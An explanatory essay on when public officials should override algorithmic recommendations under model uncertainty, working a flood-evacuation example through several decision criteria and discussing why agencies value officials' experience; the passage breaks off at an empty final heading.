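# Experienced Judgement About Model Uncertainty and Adherence to Algorithmic Recommendations in Public Decisions

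## Models, officials and the question of who decides

Public bodies often decide with the help of a model: a formula, statistical procedure or computer program that turns facts about a case into a *recommendation*, either a suggested action or a risk score. An official then makes the decision, and a statute or an employer's rule sets how far the official may depart from the recommendation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives typical cases: judges who see a risk score before they release or sentence a defendant, child-protection workers who use a predictive model to choose which families to investigate, and welfare agencies that use algorithms to determine who is eligible for benefits. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is relevant when such an official thinks the model is wrong.

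Ministers use models in much the same way for one-off decisions. By the end of April 2020, 191 countries had closed their schools nationally because of COVID-19 (Berger, Berger and colleagues, 2020, *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis*). Modelling groups disagreed about whether closures would work, and nobody yet had evidence on how much children infected one another at school. Researchers can later count a bail model's errors because courts run the same model on thousands of defendants, whereas a minister in a new pandemic has only one case to learn from.

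The division of labour between model and official continues an older dispute about rules. A rule attaches a clear consequence to clear conditions, which makes treatment consistent and predictable, while a standard leaves the official room to fit the decision to the person. The political scientist Michael Lipsky held that "street-level bureaucrats" such as judges, police officers, teachers and social workers face an "essential paradox": they must treat everyone alike and also respond to each case on its own facts. According to Green, someone has to use judgement because public policies have vague and conflicting goals and cases arise that no rule-maker foresaw. But this means relying on the morals and competence of unelected individuals, who may be biased or arbitrary.

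Agencies adopt algorithms mostly for the reasons that favour rules: accuracy, consistency, lower cost and the hope of replacing prejudiced decisions with neutral ones. But algorithms also have errors and biases, and they cannot adjust to circumstances their designers left out. Keeping an official in the process is meant as a compromise in which the algorithm provides consistency and the official attends to the individual case. Whether officials can do this is an empirical question, and Green doubts that they can.

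### Strict adherence, discretion and what lies between

*Strict adherence* is a requirement that the official follow the recommendation in every case. *Discretion* is the official's authority to choose another action, and an *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. An official may have discretion for years and never override a recommendation, out of trust in the model, habit or fear of blame. In that case the model's recommendations determine every decision, even though the official has the authority to depart from them.

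Many arrangements lie between strict adherence and full discretion. They amount to *bounded discretion*, the freedom to choose within set limits, and the limits can take several forms:

- The official may override but must record the reasons.
- The official may override only with the consent of a colleague or a superior.
- The official may override only on listed grounds, such as a fact that the model does not use.
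- The official may override in one direction only, for instance to order a precaution that the model advises against but never to cancel one.
- The official may move only a certain distance from the recommendation, or may override only in cases close to the model's cut-off.

Legislators have focused more on keeping a human in the process than on these limits. Among the provisions Green cites, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only under "meaningful human review". It is hard to see how an official who must strictly follow the algorithm's recommendations could provide such a review.

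The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act in its text of 27 July 2026, is more explicit. Whoever oversees a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, and must stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The provision does not define what would count as a good reason to override. Where a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law may waive this for police, migration and border work. Unlike most of the limits in the list above, this one places the extra burden on officials who want to follow the output rather than on those who want to depart from it.

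How tight the limits should be depends partly on how one views a recommendation. In *Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2018), the CRUISSE Network, which the UK research councils set up to study real-world decisions, distinguishes between using a model as a tool for exploring courses of action and using it as a warrant that gives a choice its authority. Strict adherence means treating every recommendation as a warrant. The network considers this reliable only when the model covers all the relevant options and outcomes and its assumptions are relevant, well understood and open to inspection. It urges great caution when people cannot agree on the probabilities, on the relevance of the data, or on which values and variables belong in the analysis.

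### Three kinds of uncertainty

An official can be unsure about a case in three quite different ways, and they do not give equally good grounds for an override.

Economists use the term *risk* for chance within a known model. Someone betting on a fair die, for example, knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Losing a sound bet of this kind is bad luck, and long experience of dice would not have prevented it.

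Unknown parameters are numbers that a model needs and that nobody has measured well. Berger and colleagues point out that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, modellers did not know how much transmission occurred in different age groups, or how infectious people were before they had symptoms. For this reason, one can accept the structure of an epidemic model and still be unsure of its forecast. Reliable data reduce this uncertainty.

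A further doubt is about the model itself, which may omit a variable that matters or link its variables in the wrong way. *Three layers of uncertainty and the role of model misspecification* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2020) uses climate policy as its example. Several climate models give different probabilities for how far temperatures will rise with carbon dioxide emissions, so a policymaker does not know which to use, and all of them may be wrong. *Model uncertainty* means not knowing which of several models is right, or whether any of them is. *Misspecification* is an error in the form of a model, as opposed to an unlucky outcome that a correct model allows for.

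Researchers classify model uncertainty in slightly different ways. Berger and colleagues group unknown parameters and rival models together as uncertainty "across models", and use uncertainty "about models" for the possibility that every candidate is flawed. The grouping makes sense to a statistician, who can list the candidate values or models and attach a probability to each. For an official, it is often more useful to separate uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about structure, because more data will usually improve a poorly measured number but may only make the users of a model with the wrong form more confident. Hansen, in *Why policymakers need to form decisions around what they don't know*, calls uncertainty within a model risk, uncertainty across known models ambiguity, and uncertainty about each model misspecification. He pictures misspecification as a vast cloud of unknown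 alternatives around each model, all of which fit the available data nearly as well as the model does. If this picture is right, an agency cannot settle an official's doubt just by showing that its model fits past data.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes two attitudes that decision-makers can take towards their own set of models. Those who face only ambiguity accept that the set is adequate in the limit but are unsure where in it the truth lies. An official who says "I would use the other department's model" is taking this attitude. Decision-makers who fear misspecification do not accept that the set is adequate even in the limit, as when an official says "none of these models was built for a river like this".

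Neither remark justifies an override by itself. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, by Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), starts from the premise that every model is a simplification and therefore misspecified. If being wrong were enough to disqualify a model, officials could override every model. They quote the statistician George Box, who drew the practical conclusion in 1976: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." To justify an override, an official needs a reason to think that the model is wrong in a way that would change the decision.

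Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between these kinds of uncertainty. Aydogan and colleagues had university students, and later risk professionals, make choices for real money about decks of black and red cards. For some decks, the subjects knew the odds of each possible mix of colours. For others, they knew the possible mixes but not the odds, and for a third kind they could not rule out mixes other than the expected ones. The subjects' attitudes to the last two kinds of deck differed from their attitudes to plain risk, and explained between 19 and 38 per cent of the variation in how the students responded to uncertainty. Yet only 22 to 41 per cent of the students, and 27 to 28 per cent of the professionals, showed preferences that followed the missing knowledge specifically, rather than the number of stages in the gamble. Choices about cards are very different from decisions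 in a public emergency, and Aydogan and colleagues call for more realistic tests. Still, the result suggests that people differ in their sensitivity to doubt about models, and that training in risk does not guarantee this sensitivity.

### The evacuation example

Suppose an emergency official must decide tonight whether to evacuate a riverside town. Evacuating causes a loss of 10, in arbitrary units, whether or not the river floods. A flood without an evacuation causes a loss of 100. If there is neither an evacuation nor a flood, the loss is zero.

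| Decision | Cost if the river floods | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 10 | 10 |
| Do not evacuate | 100 | 0 |

If the probability of a flood is *p*, the expected cost of staying (the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is 100 × *p*. Leaving costs 10 whether or not there is a flood. The two are equal when *p* is 10 per cent, the break-even chance, and evacuation has the lower expected cost only when *p* is higher than that.

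The agency's model puts the chance of a flood at 5 per cent. Staying then has an expected cost of 5, compared with 10 for evacuation, so the model's recommendation is to stay. The official, who has worked on this river for many years, knows of a second model that puts the chance at 25 per cent. Staying would then have an expected cost of 25, and evacuation would be clearly better. Suppose the models differ in form, with the agency's model assuming that the levee holds and the second allowing for its failure. The official thinks the second model may be right.

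She doubts the model but accepts the costs and the arithmetic, and she understands that a flood could come tonight even if the 5 per cent figure is correct. Her doubt matters because the two forecasts lie on opposite sides of the break-even chance. If the second model's forecast had been 8 per cent, she could have thought that model far better and still followed the recommendation.

If the official must strictly follow the recommendation, the town is not evacuated. With discretion, she may order the evacuation, but she still has to decide whether she should. That depends on how much weight the second model deserves and how to account for the possibility that both models are wrong. Decision theorists have proposed several criteria for such choices, which can lead to different decisions.

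### Two questions

The case raises two questions for the public body that employs the official: whether her doubt improves decisions, and whether anyone else can tell honest doubt from a pretext.

The official's doubt about the model could improve the decision if it rests on *private information*, meaning anything she knows about the case that the model does not use. For example, she may have seen water seeping through the levee that afternoon. Her doubt could also help if she has learned over the years where such models tend to fail. But she may simply remember the last flood too vividly. Experience produces both useful and misplaced doubt, and only evidence on how overrides turn out, like that gathered on bail judges and tax officials, can show which is more common.

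Officials have aims of their own, so they may use model uncertainty as a pretext. The *official's bias* is the gap between what the official wants and what the public body wants. An emergency manager who would be blamed for failing to evacuate a town that floods, but not for an unnecessary evacuation, has a reason to evacuate too often. One whose superior wants no disruption in the week of an election has a reason to evacuate too seldom. Either can find a respectable argument, because when there are several models, one usually supports the preferred course. The University of Chicago's *How embracing uncertainty can help policymakers during a pandemic*, a news article on the work of Hansen and his co-authors, describes how policymakers may rely only on the model whose predictions they like best, or on the one expert they listen to. Berger and colleagues recommend that policymakers check their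 choices against a formal decision rule, partly so that they can defend those choices in an inquiry. This check would expose an official who cannot explain her choice coherently, but it would be less effective against one who chose a model for the wrong reasons and can still justify it.

The outcome doesn't settle much either. Suppose that she overrides the model, the town moves out and the river stays within its banks. The dry night is only weak evidence for the agency's model, even though it makes the evacuation look like a waste of 10. The agency's model gave a dry night a probability of 95 per cent and the second model gave it 75 per cent, so the dry night shifts the odds in favour of the agency's model by a factor of only 95/75, or about 1.3. A flood would have shifted the odds by a factor of 5 the other way. Ten dry nights in a row, if they were independent and had the same two forecasts,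 would favour the agency's model by about 11 to 1. A bail court can collect ten cases in a morning, but emergencies seldom repeat so neatly. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) reproduces a 1921 passage in which the economist Frank Knight says that true uncertainty arises when one cannot form a group of instances, because the situation "is in a high degree unique". An inquiry into the evacuation would have only one dry night to go on, and could not tell from it whether the official had honestly doubted the model or had only found it convenient to do so.

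## How doubt about a model changes the right decision

Even if the emergency official's doubt is honest, she still has to turn it into a decision. Staying has an expected cost of 5 under the agency's model and 25 under the second, while evacuating costs 10 under both. Neither action *dominates* the other, because each is worse under one of the models. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, points out that there is no optimal way to choose in such a case. A decision-maker can only pick one of several reasonable criteria, and these can favor different actions.

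### Averaging the models

The most familiar criterion is *model averaging*. The official gives each model a probability of being right, uses those probabilities to average the forecasts, and then treats the average as if it were a known chance. If the second model has weight *w*, the averaged chance of a flood is

0.05 × (1 − *w*) + 0.25 × *w* = 0.05 + 0.20*w*.

This exceeds the break-even chance of 10 per cent when *w* exceeds 25 per cent, so she should evacuate if she thinks the second model has more than a one in four chance of being right. She can think the agency's model is probably correct and still have good reason to override it, because a wrong decision to stay is much worse than a wrong decision to leave.

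The weight *w* is hard to find. Berger and colleagues object that this approach requires policymakers to state probabilities without telling them which ones make sense, and never lets them answer "I don't know". If an official can only say that the second model's weight is between a tenth and a half, the expected cost of staying is anywhere from 7 to 15. Leaving costs 10, so the official still can't tell which option is better.

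Averaging also treats doubt about models like the chance in a roll of dice. The *smooth ambiguity* criterion, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, keeps the weights but drops that assumption. Before averaging, the official passes each model's expected loss through a curve that makes large losses count more than proportionally. Suppose the curve is exp(loss/10). Staying then scores 1.65 under the agency's model and 12.18 under the second, while evacuating scores 2.72 under both. The average score for staying exceeds 2.72 once the second model's weight passes about 10 per cent, so an official with this degree of aversion to model uncertainty orders the evacuation at a much lower weight than one who simply averages the losses. The steepness of the curve reflects the official's attitude to model uncertainty and cannot be estimated from flood records.

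### Worst cases and regrets

Other criteria do not rely on a single set of weights. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 that a decision-maker judge each action by its result under the model least favourable to it. The loss is then 25 for staying and 10 for evacuating, so the official evacuates. She would do the same even if she thought the second model had only one chance in a thousand of being right, so many people find Wald's criterion too cautious.

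*Maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, is a milder version of Wald's rule. The official considers every weighting of the models that she finds reasonable and judges each action by the weighting that is worst for it. If she can't rule out any weighting, she gets the same answer as under Wald's rule and evacuates. If her range for the second model's weight runs from a tenth to a half, the worst expected cost of staying is 15, and she again evacuates. But if she is confident that the weight is at most a fifth, the worst expected cost is 9, and she stays. Her decision depends on the highest weight she can't rule out, so someone who opposes evacuation has to show that the second model deserves less than a quarter of the weight, whereas under averaging both sides would have argued about the best single estimate.

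In his work on public policy, Manski mostly uses *minimax regret*, which chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. An action's regret is its extra cost compared with the best action under the same model. If the agency's model is right, evacuating costs 10 and staying costs 5, so evacuating has a regret of 5. If the second model is right, staying costs 25 and evacuating costs 10, so staying has a regret of 15. Evacuating has the smaller maximum regret, so the official evacuates.

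Maxmin and minimax regret lead to the same decision here only because the second forecast is so high. If the second forecast had been 12 per cent, the worst expected cost of staying would have been 12, and a maxmin official would still have evacuated. An official who minimises regret would have stayed, because the regret from staying would have been only 2, against 5 for evacuating. Maxmin does not count what an unnecessary evacuation wastes. In this example, the two criteria lead to different decisions whenever the second forecast is between 10 and 15 per cent.

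Minimising the largest possible regret can also favour dividing the risk. If the official could evacuate a fraction *d* of the town at a proportionate cost, her regret would be 5*d* under the agency's model and 15(1 − *d*) under the second. The two are equal when *d* is three quarters, and the largest possible regret is then 3.75, lower than if she evacuated everyone or no one. Manski recommends a similar approach to pandemics, which he calls *adaptive diversification*. Some places suppress the disease while others only slow it, and the government moves more places to whichever policy works better as results come in. This protects against making a gross error everywhere at once. It suits an agency with many towns on similar rivers better than an official deciding for one town on one night, and someone has to be willing to explain to people in one town why their neighbours left and they did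 not.

One approach leads to the opposite decision. The economist Truman Bewley suggested that people who cannot rank two options should keep doing what they are already doing. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, applies this idea to interest rates. The central bank changes the rate only when it falls outside the range that the bank's uncertain forecasts can justify. The river town's people are at home, and evacuation is cheaper under only one of the two models, so the official leaves them there. If they had already moved out, the same reasoning would keep them away. An agency could turn this into a strict test for overrides by treating its recommendation as the status quo. Officials could then depart from it only when another action was better under every model they took seriously.

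The choice of decision criterion can matter as much as the choice of model. Berger and colleagues show this with a simplified decision about closing schools, using three models of how COVID-19 might spread. In all three, each extra week of closure costs more than the last. In the first model, which resembles influenza, children transmit the disease readily and each extra week brings the same benefit, so a minister who knew this model was right would close schools for 20 weeks. In the second, which resembles earlier coronavirus outbreaks, closure brings no benefit, so the minister would keep schools open. In the third, closure helps alongside other measures, but less with each extra week, and the minister would close schools for 10 weeks.

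| Criterion | Length of closure |
|---|---|
| Averaging with equal weights | 10 weeks |
| Smooth ambiguity with equal weights | 12 weeks |
| Maxmin over several weightings | 13 weeks |
| Maxmin over single models (Wald) | 20 weeks |

All four ministers have the same models and costs, yet one closes the schools for twice as long as another. The figures come from an illustration, and Berger and colleagues left misspecification out of it for simplicity, so they are no guide to how long real schools should have closed. But they show that saying "we followed the models" does not fully justify a decision.

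### Doubt without a second model

All these criteria need a list of models. Often an official has only one model and a sense that it may be wrong in ways nobody has written down. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed the *multiplier criterion* for this situation. They adapted it from robust control, a branch of engineering that deals with steering a system when the equations describing it are only approximate. The official scores each action by

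*T* × log E[exp(loss/*T*)],

where log is the natural logarithm, E is the average under the model she has, and *T* measures her trust in that model. A low *T* means strong doubt.

If the official uses only the agency's model, evacuating scores 10 at any *T*, because its loss of 10 is certain. Staying brings a loss of 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise none. At *T* = 100, the average inside the logarithm is 0.95 + 0.05 × 2.718 = 1.086. Its logarithm is 0.082, which multiplied by *T* gives a score of 8.2, so she stays. At *T* = 50, the average is 0.95 + 0.05 × 7.389 = 1.319 and the score is 13.9, so she evacuates on the same forecast. The decision switches at a *T* of about 73. The score for staying falls towards the expected loss of 5 as *T* becomes very high, and climbs towards 100, the full loss from the flood, as *T* approaches zero.

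One can derive the formula by imagining an opponent who may replace the agency's 5 per cent, *p*, with any other chance *q*. The opponent wants staying to look as costly as possible but pays a penalty for moving away from the agency's forecast. The penalty is *T* times the *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

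The opponent therefore chooses *q* to maximise 100*q* minus this penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = exp(100/*T*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The odds of a flood rise by a factor of exp(100/*T*). With more than two outcomes, the opponent multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(loss/*T*) and rescales the results to sum to one, so the probabilities of the worst outcomes grow by the largest factor. Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*. Substituting the tilted probabilities into the opponent's sum gives the official's score.

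At *T* = 100, the tilted chance of a flood is 12.5 per cent and the expected cost of staying is 12.5. Subtracting the penalty of 4.3 leaves 8.2. At *T* = 50, the tilted chance is 28 per cent, and the penalty reduces the expected cost of staying from 28 to 13.9. With a low enough *T*, the official can use the agency's model alone and reach roughly the same forecast as the second model, which she might never have heard of.

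Both tilted figures are *worst-case forecasts*, which are tilted towards bad outcomes to help people choose a *robust decision*, one that gives acceptable results under many models. The official's best single forecast is still 5 per cent, so she would be misreporting her own view if she told the mayor that the town had a 28 per cent chance of flooding. She also cannot decide just by comparing a worst-case forecast with the break-even chance. At *T* = 100 the tilted chance is above 10 per cent and she still stays, because the penalty offsets part of the tilt.

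Researchers often set a lower limit on *T* by checking how well past data could distinguish the tilted model from the original. Suppose the agency has records of ten comparable nights, and a statistician has to guess from the number of floods whether the true chance was 5 per cent or the tilted figure. If the tilted chance is 12.5 per cent, the statistician would guess wrongly about a third of the time. The records hardly rule out that figure, so it is reasonable to guard against it. If the tilted chance is 28 per cent, as it is when *T* = 50, the error rate drops to about 13 per cent, and an official who insists on that *T* is guarding against something the records make rather unlikely. The test ties *T* to evidence, but somebody still has to decide what error rate is low enough.

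### When doubt calls for less, and when for more

Many public decisions are about how much to do. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that uncertainty about a policy's effect is a reason to do less of it. Suppose a dam operator upstream wants to lower the river by a target amount *g*. Each unit of gate opening lowers it by an uncertain amount with mean *b* and variance *s*², and both overshooting and undershooting do harm in proportion to the square of the miss. For a dose *x*, the expected loss is

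(*bx* − *g*)² + *s*²*x*².

The first term is the average miss. The second is the spread of possible results, which grows with the dose because every extra unit of opening carries its own uncertainty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best dose:

*x* = *bg*/(*b*² + *s*²).

With *b* = 1 and no uncertainty, an operator who wants a fall of 10 centimetres opens the gate by 10 units. With *s* = 0.5, the best opening is 10/1.25 = 8 units. This falls 2 centimetres short on average, but its expected loss is 20, compared with 25 for the full opening, which hits the target on average.

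This holds only when the doubt concerns the effect of the action. If the operator knew exactly what the gate did but was unsure how much rain would fall, that uncertainty would add the same amount to the loss at every dose, and the best opening would still be 10. Even substantial doubt about the effect only reduces the dose. When the standard deviation *s* is as large as *b* itself, the operator should still open the gate half as far as under certainty, so Brainard's result does not support an official who cites uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

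Three decades later, work using robust control seemed to contradict it. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, recalls that several early applications to monetary policy implied that central banks should react more strongly to bad news when they doubt their models, and suggests that this may be why some central bankers were cool toward robust control. One intuition, from the Reserve Bank of Australia's paper, is that the worst model for a central bank is one in which interest rates have little effect on inflation and output, so a bank that guards against this model must move rates further to get the same response.

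Suppose the dam operator fears that the gate may be weaker than the model assumes, with an effect anywhere between 0.5 and 1 per unit, and wants to minimise the largest possible miss. The best opening is then 13.3 units, which overshoots by 3.3 centimetres if the gate is strong and falls short by 3.3 if it is weak. But if the effect could equally be weaker or stronger than the model assumes, between 0.5 and 1.5, the best opening by the same criterion is 10 units, the same as without doubt. So the stronger action comes mainly from the one-sided fear that the gate is weak, and less from attention to the worst case. An operator who averaged over all effects between 0.5 and 1 would open the gate by 12.9 units, almost as much. Barlevy's *Robustness and macroeconomic policy* (2011) likewise argues that concern about worst cases does not always lead to a more aggressive policy. In the studies that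 the Australian paper reviews, the reaction also weakened as researchers specified more exactly what was uncertain.

The same dispute arose over COVID-19 in March 2020, when some officials and scientists argued that governments should hold back from lockdowns because nobody knew whether they would work. *Epidemic responses under uncertainty* (Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis, 2023) tested this reasoning with a model that combines an epidemic with an economy. Early estimates of the share of cases that ended in death ranged from 0.08 to 13 per cent, and estimates of how many people each carrier would infect ranged from 1.5 to 12. In the paper's simulation, a planner who averages over the possibilities isolates about half the population around eight weeks into the pandemic and ends the quarantine after about 15 weeks. A planner who is averse to model uncertainty isolates a quarter of the population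 at once, reaches 60 per cent in ten weeks, and keeps some restrictions for almost 25 weeks.

Uncertainty about the disease made the planner stricter, while uncertainty about the economic cost of quarantine made it more lenient. The first effect was larger because deaths are permanent and an underestimated epidemic grows exponentially, whereas the model treats lost output as mostly temporary. A reader who believes that closures do lasting harm, for instance to children's education, could accept the method but reject the result. The model also leaves out how households would change their behaviour, which could make a quarantine either less costly or less effective.

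An official who overrides a recommendation because she was unsure has to say what she was unsure of and which mistake would have been harder to undo. Uncertainty alone is an incomplete reason, whether it led her to do less or more.

### Too much doubt

In the evacuation example, the official can lower *T* as far as she likes and still get an answer, because the flood can cost at most 100. If losses have no upper limit, the multiplier criterion can fail altogether. Suppose that high water will also damage bridges and farmland, whether or not people leave. The damage is 20*z*², where *z* is the error, in metres, in the forecast of the river's level, and the agency's model gives *z* a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected damage is 20. The official's score for it is

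−(*T*/2) × log(1 − 40/*T*).

This comes to 25.5 at *T* = 100, 40.2 at *T* = 50 and 76 at *T* = 41. At *T* = 40 it is infinite, because the imaginary opponent can keep making larger errors more likely and the extra damage always exceeds the penalty. Robust-control theorists call this *breakdown*. The damage is the same whether the town stays or leaves, so both actions have an infinite score and the criterion cannot rank them.

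Breakdown means that the official has asked for more protection against error than any available action can give. It is not a reason to do nothing, because doing nothing has an infinite score too. Similarly, in an informal argument, an official who declares that no model can be trusted at all has lost her reason to override the agency's model, since she has also given up any grounds for thinking that evacuation would be better.

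Under *robust satisficing*, the official decides how large a loss she can accept and then chooses the action that stays within that limit for the widest range of errors in the model. Robust control instead has her decide how much to doubt the model and then choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose she can accept an expected loss of 12. Staying is then acceptable as long as the true chance of a flood is no more than 12 per cent, so the agency's forecast of 5 per cent can be up to 7 percentage points too low. Evacuation brings a loss of 10 however wrong the forecast is, so she evacuates. If she can accept a loss of only 8, evacuation exceeds her limit, but staying is acceptable as long as the forecast is no more than 3 points too low, so she stays. If her limit is 4, neither action meets it even when the forecast is exactly right.

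Van den End and Ben-Haim (2021), in *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic*, prefer robust satisficing to robust control and find features of it in how European governments and central banks responded to the pandemic. Their comparison shows that the idea can describe real policy, but not that it produced better results than another method would have. Robust satisficing may be more practical for officials, who may find it easier to say what loss would be unacceptable than to choose a value of *T*. But a strict limit on losses can sound prudent and still encourage gambling, as it did when the official in the example bet on the town staying dry.

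### If doubt can be a formula, why leave it to an official?

All these criteria reduce doubt about a model to a calculation that an agency can do in advance. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends discretion on the ground that models are uncertain. *Navigating uncertainty* (2021), Bocconi University's account of *Rational policymaking during a pandemic* by Berger, Berger and colleagues (2021), describes a formal decision rule as a function that links observed data to the best action. An agency could adopt such a function and require strict adherence to it. In the flood example, each criterion becomes a trigger that a clerk with no knowledge of rivers could apply.

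| Criterion | What the agency settles in advance | Evacuate when |
|---|---|---|
| Model averaging | The models and their weights | The averaged forecast is above 10% |
| Maxmin over models | The models | Any forecast is above 10% |
| Minimax regret | The models | The highest forecast is further above 10% than the lowest is below it |
| Bewley's inertia, with the town at home | The models | Every forecast is above 10% |
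| Multiplier, *T* = 100 | One model and *T* | Its forecast is above 6.1% |
| Multiplier, *T* = 50 | One model and *T* | Its forecast is above 3.5% |

Economists have long looked for rules of this kind in monetary policy. A *simple robust rule* sets the interest rate using a fixed formula based on a few figures, such as inflation and output. Its designers choose how strongly the rate responds to these figures so that the rule performs tolerably in several rival models of the economy, even if it is not the best rule in any of them. Andrew Levin and John Williams's *Robust monetary policy with competing reference models* (2003) is an example of this work.

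The objection succeeds against an official who doubts models in general. Her doubt would apply equally to every river on every night, so the agency can allow for it once by lowering the trigger. Adding her own doubt on top can do harm. If the agency has already lowered its trigger from 10 to 3.5 per cent because its model may be wrong, and she orders an evacuation at 2 per cent for the same reason, she has counted the same doubt twice.

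But someone has to choose a formula's inputs, including which models to consider. Manski (2023) explains in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* that decision theory takes the list of possible states of the world, the measure of welfare and the criterion itself as given, and offers no method for choosing them. In the school-closure example, somebody had to think of comparing COVID-19 with earlier coronaviruses as well as with influenza. Without that model on the list, no criterion could have accounted for the possibility that closures would bring no benefit.

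Someone must also decide how much to doubt the models, by choosing the weights, the curve or *T*. Valentina Bosetti, one of the economists behind the pandemic work, says in *Navigating uncertainty* that picking the best rule for a situation "remains a non-trivial problem", although formal rules can eliminate bad options. Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy* treats the choice as a matter of the preferences and priorities of policymakers and their constituents. The choice requires human judgement, but not obviously that of the official on duty. If *T* expresses how cautious the public wants to be, the agency can set it openly and in advance, so that it does not vary with who is on shift. The agency can largely do the same with the list of models. Experience may therefore be more valuable in the people who design the rule than in those who apply it.

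The case for giving the official on duty discretion is stronger when she has private information. Suppose she starts with a weight of 15 per cent on the second model, in which the levee may fail. The averaged chance of a flood is 8 per cent, so she stays. Then she sees water seeping through the levee, which she thinks is four times as likely if the second model is right. Her weight on that model rises to 41 per cent and the averaged chance of a flood to 13 per cent, so she should evacuate. The agency could make seepage an input to its rule, and should if seepage is common. Until it does, only someone with discretion can use the observation.

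Some surprises lie outside the set of models. Manski notes that decision theory allows for "known unknowns" on the decision-maker's list and assumes that nothing else can happen. The multiplier criterion goes somewhat further by guarding against unnamed models close to the agency's own, but it does this through exponential tilting, which only multiplies probabilities that the model already contains. Suppose a loaded barge has broken loose upstream and is drifting towards the levee, and the agency's model gives such an accident a probability of zero. Zero multiplied by exp(loss/*T*) is still zero, however low *T* is and however large the loss. The agency can add drifting barges to its model later, but in the meantime the town depends on an official who hears about the barge, recognises that the forecast omits it, and has the authority to order people out.

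## Why public bodies choose people who appreciate doubt

The agency has to appoint that official long before any barge breaks loose. It cannot ask candidates how they would handle an accident that nobody has thought of, so it has to assess their judgement in general. Knight (1921) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that organisations deal with unmeasurable uncertainty mainly by choosing people.

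### Knight's argument

In Knight's example, nobody can predict the exact movements a machine operator will have to make, but a foreman can judge quite accurately whether the operator can cope with the irregularities of the work. The superintendent judges the foreman in the same way, and so on up to the owners, who choose the head of the firm. Higher posts depend less on knowledge of machines and more on knowing who has that knowledge, so a good superintendent may even make a poor foreman. Knight thought this was even more true of politics, where he said it was hardly an exaggeration that an officeholder's business is to get the job and then find someone else to do it.

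It can be easier to judge a person than a decision because a person makes many decisions, and good and bad luck partly cancel out over a career, as they do across an insurer's policies. An agency may have reason to believe that an official's overrides are usually right even when it can't tell whether a particular one is. Knight's argument is about ability, but governments also choose officials for their preferences. Kenneth Rogoff, for example, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

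The argument assumes that good judgement in past cases carries over to new kinds of cases, and that the people choosing can recognise good judgement. On the second assumption, Knight says that employers use direct evidence of performance as far as they can, which is "usually not very far", and otherwise rely on an intuitive sense of personality. He compares this to reading emotions from the lines of a face. Yet he concludes from the existence and success of large organisations that knowledge of people's abilities is more accurate than direct knowledge of things.

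This evidence is weaker for public bodies than for firms. A firm that keeps choosing bad managers loses money and may close, whereas a flood agency with bad managers usually carries on. In Knight's firm, the owners who choose the manager also bear the losses from a bad choice, but when a minister appoints an emergency official, most of the losses fall on people in the river town.

### What experience can teach about a model

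An official who works with a model needs a narrower skill than the one Knight described. She has to know how far to trust that model in the case in front of her.

Appreciating doubt about a model largely means knowing where it has failed before. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a machine-learned weather model alongside its older one, which solves the equations of physics. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in the 2025 hurricane season the new model predicted the paths of storms better than the old one but had practically no skill at predicting their strength. A forecaster who knew only that the new model was good at hurricanes would have trusted it too much on wind speeds.

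Such knowledge goes out of date. The meteorologist Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, explains that the European Centre introduced a correction in August 2026. In tests on the 2025 storms, it cut the error in storm strength to a third. But it applied only to the model's single forecast, not its ensemble, the set of slightly different runs that professional forecasters prefer. So in September 2026, a forecaster had to know which of the two she was looking at before she could decide whether to doubt it.

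Experience also includes knowing what went into a model. Michael Brennan, the director of the US National Hurricane Center, says in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* that earlier machine-learned models forecast hurricane strength poorly because their developers had trained them on large-scale data that were not specific to hurricanes. His staff helped Google train its DeepMind model on the centre's reconstructions of past storms, and he gives this as one reason they are willing to rely on it. Similarly, the river official may know that one upstream gauge sticks in high water, or that the agency's engineers fitted their model to floods from before a housing estate replaced the meadows.

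It is harder to learn why a machine-learned model fails than why a physics-based model does. When a physics-based model goes wrong, a forecaster can sometimes trace the error to a cause, such as a badly measured wind, and expect errors in other storms where that cause is present. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Lowry and the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy both say that they do not know why the new models get a forecast right. Without an explanation, forecasters have only the model's record, which helps them anticipate the kinds of failure that have already happened.

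Experience can also teach an official to doubt a model less. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models initially forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the Florida Panhandle. The centre's forecasters stayed close to DeepMind's forecast from the first advisory, and the storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. One storm is a weak test, but the forecasters had a better reason for their choice because they had already watched the model through a full season.

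### When experience deserves trust

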